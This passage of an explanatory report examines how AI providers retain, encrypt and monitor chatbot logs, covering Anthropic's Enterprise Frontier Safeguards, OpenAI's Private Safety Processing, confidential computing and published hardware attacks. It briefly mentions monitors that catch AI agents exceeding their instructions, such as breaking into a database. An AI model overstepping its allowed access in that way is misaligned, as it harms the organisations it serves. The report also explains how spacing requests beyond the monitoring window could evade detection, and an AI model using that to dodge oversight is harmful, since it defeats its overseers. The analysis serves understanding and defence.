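- how many misuse cases the company could have caught by checking one request at a time. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, some through automated safeguards and others through investigations
- how many of those accounts had ZDR
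- why Anthropic chose 30 days over seven or 14
- what share of conversations it flags and keeps for longer, and how often its reviewers open them
- how many customers it has exempted
- how often OpenAI has used its Safety Retention clause

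## Logs held by the customer or unreadable by the provider

Anthropic requires 30 days of logs for its most capable models because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that search a business customer's conversations for such misuse without letting the provider's staff read them. Apple, Google and a small company called Confer go further for some consumer services by processing prompts on hardware designed to keep even its operator from reading them.

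### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose a bank's analyst uses Fable to work on a merger. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, the request still goes to the servers of Anthropic or the cloud company that sells the bank access, and the model still processes it in readable form. Classifiers check the request separately from other requests, as they do under zero data retention (ZDR). The prompt and reply then go into storage in the bank's cloud account, where the bank can encrypt them with its own key. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after this transfer.

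Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the stored traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs that someone has stolen the bank's credentials, and AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into an internal database. When they find something, they generate a report called a Safety Case, which the bank's security staff collect. The report contains no prompts or replies, so the staff have to look up the conversations in their own logs. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company reviews the text. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or from Google, the cloud company runs the monitoring.

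The bank controls the key, but the provider can still use it. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the key for a customer's chats and files sits in the customer's account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic uses it there. EFS must work in a similar way, because no system can search text that it cannot decrypt. The bank can withdraw the key and gets a record of each use. However, an intruder inside the monitoring system could also use the key, and a few extra entries in that record might go unnoticed among the thousands that routine monitoring creates.

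Warnings sent to the customer would tip off an intelligence service's front company, as would the notices under OpenAI's Safety Retention clause. Anthropic has not said whether it receives a copy of the warnings. Its main protection here is offering EFS only to organisations it considers eligible, but the scientists who reached Claude covertly in May 2026 did so through companies with ZDR.

Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the length matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. If an attacker waited longer than the window between steps, no two steps would ever fall within it together.

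Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now use EFS to keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The public beta covers Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so two EFS customers may have quite different exposure.

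Arrangements for Amazon's customers have changed several times in six months. In mid-2026, Securosis complained in *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that companies could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they let Anthropic receive and keep their prompts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now labels that setting "legacy" and has its own staff do any human review. According to a version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that predates the public beta, customers eligible for EFS have zero data retention until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. If a customer lets Bedrock process requests in several regions, AWS stores the text in the region that handled the request, which could be in another country.

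### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its own design, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. In this design, conversations under zero data retention (ZDR) stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

In both arrangements, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any problem its automated systems find, and decides whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it using its own records. OpenAI's staff see the text only if the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to check. AWS has a similar exception on Bedrock.

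OpenAI therefore keeps the kind of alert that Anthropic says it sends to the customer. Keeping the alert works better when the customer is the attacker, but OpenAI must then judge the case without seeing the text that triggered it. A security company that tests its clients' networks could trigger the same alert as a hacker. It can clear itself only by handing over the confidential text that the system was supposed to protect, and a hacker can refuse to do so.

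Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without some form of memory. OpenAI's system might reread the text in the customer's storage, which would require standing access to that storage. It might instead keep a compact representation of each conversation, such as an embedding. These representations would also be sensitive, since Pham and colleagues used embeddings to link anonymous prompts to known users. OpenAI has not said which method it uses.

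OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but neither the paper nor a general release appears to have come out by early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, citing Bloomberg, and noted that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim until the paper came out.

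OpenAI has also not said where the analysis runs or how far back it reaches. Neither company has said whether its system can compare requests from different customers, which it would need to do to catch someone like the French-speaking activist who rotated between stolen keys.

Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the abstract for the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and confidential computing can support safety checks without routine human access to users' data. The team builds such infrastructure, so this may indicate OpenAI's direction. The abstract lists incidents, appeals, software updates and deciding whom to trust as remaining challenges.

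### One prompt through confidential computing

Confidential computing means processing data inside hardware designed so that the machine's operator cannot read it. If the trade official's chatbot used it, the draft negotiating position would take this route:

1. When the server starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint. The processor also creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside its protected area.
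2. The official's device asks the server for *attestation*, which is proof of which code is running. The server returns the fingerprint and its public key, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies.
3. The device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public list of releases. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The device encrypts the draft so that only the server's private key can open it. The provider's network equipment carries text that it cannot read.
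5. The hardware decrypts the draft inside the protected area, where the model writes its reply. The processor encrypts anything it sends out to ordinary memory chips, so an administrator who inspects that memory sees scrambled data.
6. The server encrypts the reply for the official's device, then discards the temporary keys and the text.

An intruder who arrives the next day finds no copy of the draft. The retention period R in the earlier formula, N(R + D), is zero, so an intruder who gets past the hardware protections gets only the conversations that pass through during the intrusion.

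Attestation shows which code a server is running, but not whether that code is harmless. If the approved release copied every prompt to a hidden file, the user's device would still confirm the fingerprint and send the prompt. The protection therefore depends on how carefully someone examines each release.

### Apple, Google and Confer

In June 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone on servers that use Apple's own chips. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who took over one server therefore could not steer a chosen person's requests to it. Apple publishes every software release in a log that it cannot alter without detection, lets researchers run the software on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most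 serious flaws.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, starting with features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. It runs on Google's AI chips and on protected machines with AMD processors. The security firm NCC Group, which reviewed it for Google, found that someone could in principle use timing to link a request to a user despite the relay. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

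Both systems were built for single tasks, while Confer is a complete chatbot with saved history. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the messaging app Signal, launched Confer in December 2025. The user's device derives a key from a *passkey*, a login credential that replaces a password, and uses that key to encrypt the chat history. Confer's servers store the history but cannot read it. This weakens the argument that providers need readable archives so that users can keep their old chats.

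Confer has drawbacks that would matter more to a large provider. It runs openly available models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones, and its staff cannot search conversations for the kind of misuse that Anthropic's investigators found in their logs. Confer's privacy would protect a spy planning an operation as well as an official discussing a divorce.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers broke the protections of the most common server chips several times in 2025 and early 2026.

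| Attack | Published | Access the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Brief physical access, with a device costing about $50 | Read protected data on Intel chips and defeated attestation on AMD chips |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Physical access, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Control of the server's software | Broke the isolation on AMD chips; AMD issued fixes |
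| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD systems |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the server's software | Interfered with protected programs on AMD chips; AMD issued fixes |

The most damaging result is a stolen attestation key, which lets an attacker run altered software on an unprotected machine and still produce a valid signature. The official's device would accept the signature and encrypt the draft for a machine that records everything. TEE.fail also showed that such keys could undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, which do most of a chatbot's computing.

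Intel and AMD responded that they do not claim their products stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank worried about remote hackers, but less satisfactory for a user who wants protection from the company that owns the data center or from the government of the country where it is located.

Still, these attacks are much more work than copying a database. An intelligence service would have to place someone in a data centre or take control of the servers' software, then maintain that access, because there would be no old conversations to copy. If it captured one server in 10,000 and the provider spread requests evenly, it would see about 0.01% of them. Each captured request might still reveal much of a conversation, because a chatbot normally needs the earlier messages to continue it.

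Encryption also leaves the pattern of the traffic visible. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack in which an observer on the network measures the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry a chatbot's reply. A program can often use these measurements to detect whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others added random padding to make this harder. Protected hardware on the server does not prevent the attack. Intelligence services are better placed than most attackers to watch networks.

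### Orders to change the software

Governments that cannot get readable data from a company sometimes order it to change its product. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the order. The Washington Post reported that the British government secretly ordered Apple in January 2025 to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. The following month, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain instead of weakening it.

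Public attestation makes a secret order harder to carry out. If a government told Apple to record prompts on its AI servers, Apple would have to list the altered release publicly, or iPhones would not send prompts to servers running it. Researchers might then notice the change, but they would have to find it in a large body of software, much of which Apple publishes only in compiled form, which is hard to read.

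The check itself is a weaker point because Apple also writes the iPhone software that performs it, and a government could order a change to that software instead. Chatbots that run in a browser are more exposed, since the company's server supplies the checking code each time the user opens the page and could send one person an altered version. A government could also compel the chip manufacturer. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Apple are all American, so a European ministry that adopted confidential computing to escape American law would still depend on signatures from American companies.

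The same problem affects customer-held logs. If the ministry stores its logs with Amazon and its key in Amazon's key service, one American company holds both. Amazon says it designed the service so that its staff cannot extract keys, but a court order could test that design. Holding its own logs would at least help the ministry in an ordinary lawsuit. A litigant would have to request them from the ministry, which could contest the demand, whereas the users affected by the 2025 order to OpenAI had no say.

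### One large store or many smaller ones

When customers hold their own logs, a thief cannot steal them all in one break-in. This reduces the average loss only if customers protect their logs better than the provider would. The table assumes 500 business customers and independent break-ins, and its yearly risks are invented for illustration.

| | One store at the provider, 1% risk a year | 500 stores, 2% risk each | 500 stores, 0.5% risk each |
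|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of customers exposed per year | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Chance that a thief gets at least one customer's logs | 1% | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| Chance that a thief gets every customer's logs | 1% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The right choice depends on what an intelligence service wants. A service hoping to match conversations across thousands of organisations would much prefer a single store of logs, while one interested in a particular defence supplier cares only about how well that supplier guards its own account.

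Customers often secure their accounts poorly. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to enter companies' accounts at the cloud firm Snowflake, without breaching Snowflake's own systems. The accounts they entered did not require a second proof of identity at login. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that might have been exposed. The criminals stole call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

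Customers can make similar mistakes with AI logs. In *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization*, AWS warns administrators that a rule preventing staff from changing the retention setting does not turn retention off. New accounts inherit a default, so someone has to set each one to zero, and a medium-sized company may have 50 to 100. AWS also cautions that telling Bedrock not to store a response may only hide it from the customer, because some models still keep the data for safety review.

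Customers' logs are also less separate than the table suggests, because the monitoring system has permission to read many of them. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, even though each organisation had its own mailboxes. An intruder who took over Anthropic's monitoring could similarly reach every log it was allowed to analyse, until customers noticed and withdrew access.

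That case also provides the best argument for giving customers their own records. The State Department discovered the intrusion by examining logs of who had opened its mail, and told Microsoft, which had not noticed. A well-staffed customer can catch an intruder that the provider misses. But Help Net Security points out that under EFS the customer has to provide staff to review the alerts, and it also pays for the storage. The largest banks, which helped Anthropic design the system, already have teams for this. A small law firm or regional military supplier probably does not, and may be safer leaving its logs with a provider that keeps them briefly and watches them closely.

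Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, announced that companies in regulated industries can now run Claude inside their own data centres on Amazon's equipment. This keeps conversations on the customer's premises, as government-only systems do. It also puts working copies of the model in more buildings, and the National Security Agency says the labs' models are among the things foreign services are trying to steal.

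None of these arrangements covers most people's conversations, since neither EFS nor Private Safety Processing applies to consumer accounts. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to add encryption on the user's device to ChatGPT, but it does not appear to have done so. Marlinspike said in March 2026 that he was working with Meta to bring Confer's technology to Meta's assistant, where it could reach far more people than through Confer itself.

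If providers could not read consumers' chats, they could not use them for training or, in some cases, advertising, and they would lose much of their ability to investigate misuse on plans that anyone can join. They therefore have reasons to be slow to make this change for consumer accounts. A bank can keep its merger plans under its own encryption key, but if one of its bankers asks ChatGPT about a gambling debt from a personal account, OpenAI stores the question in a form it can read.
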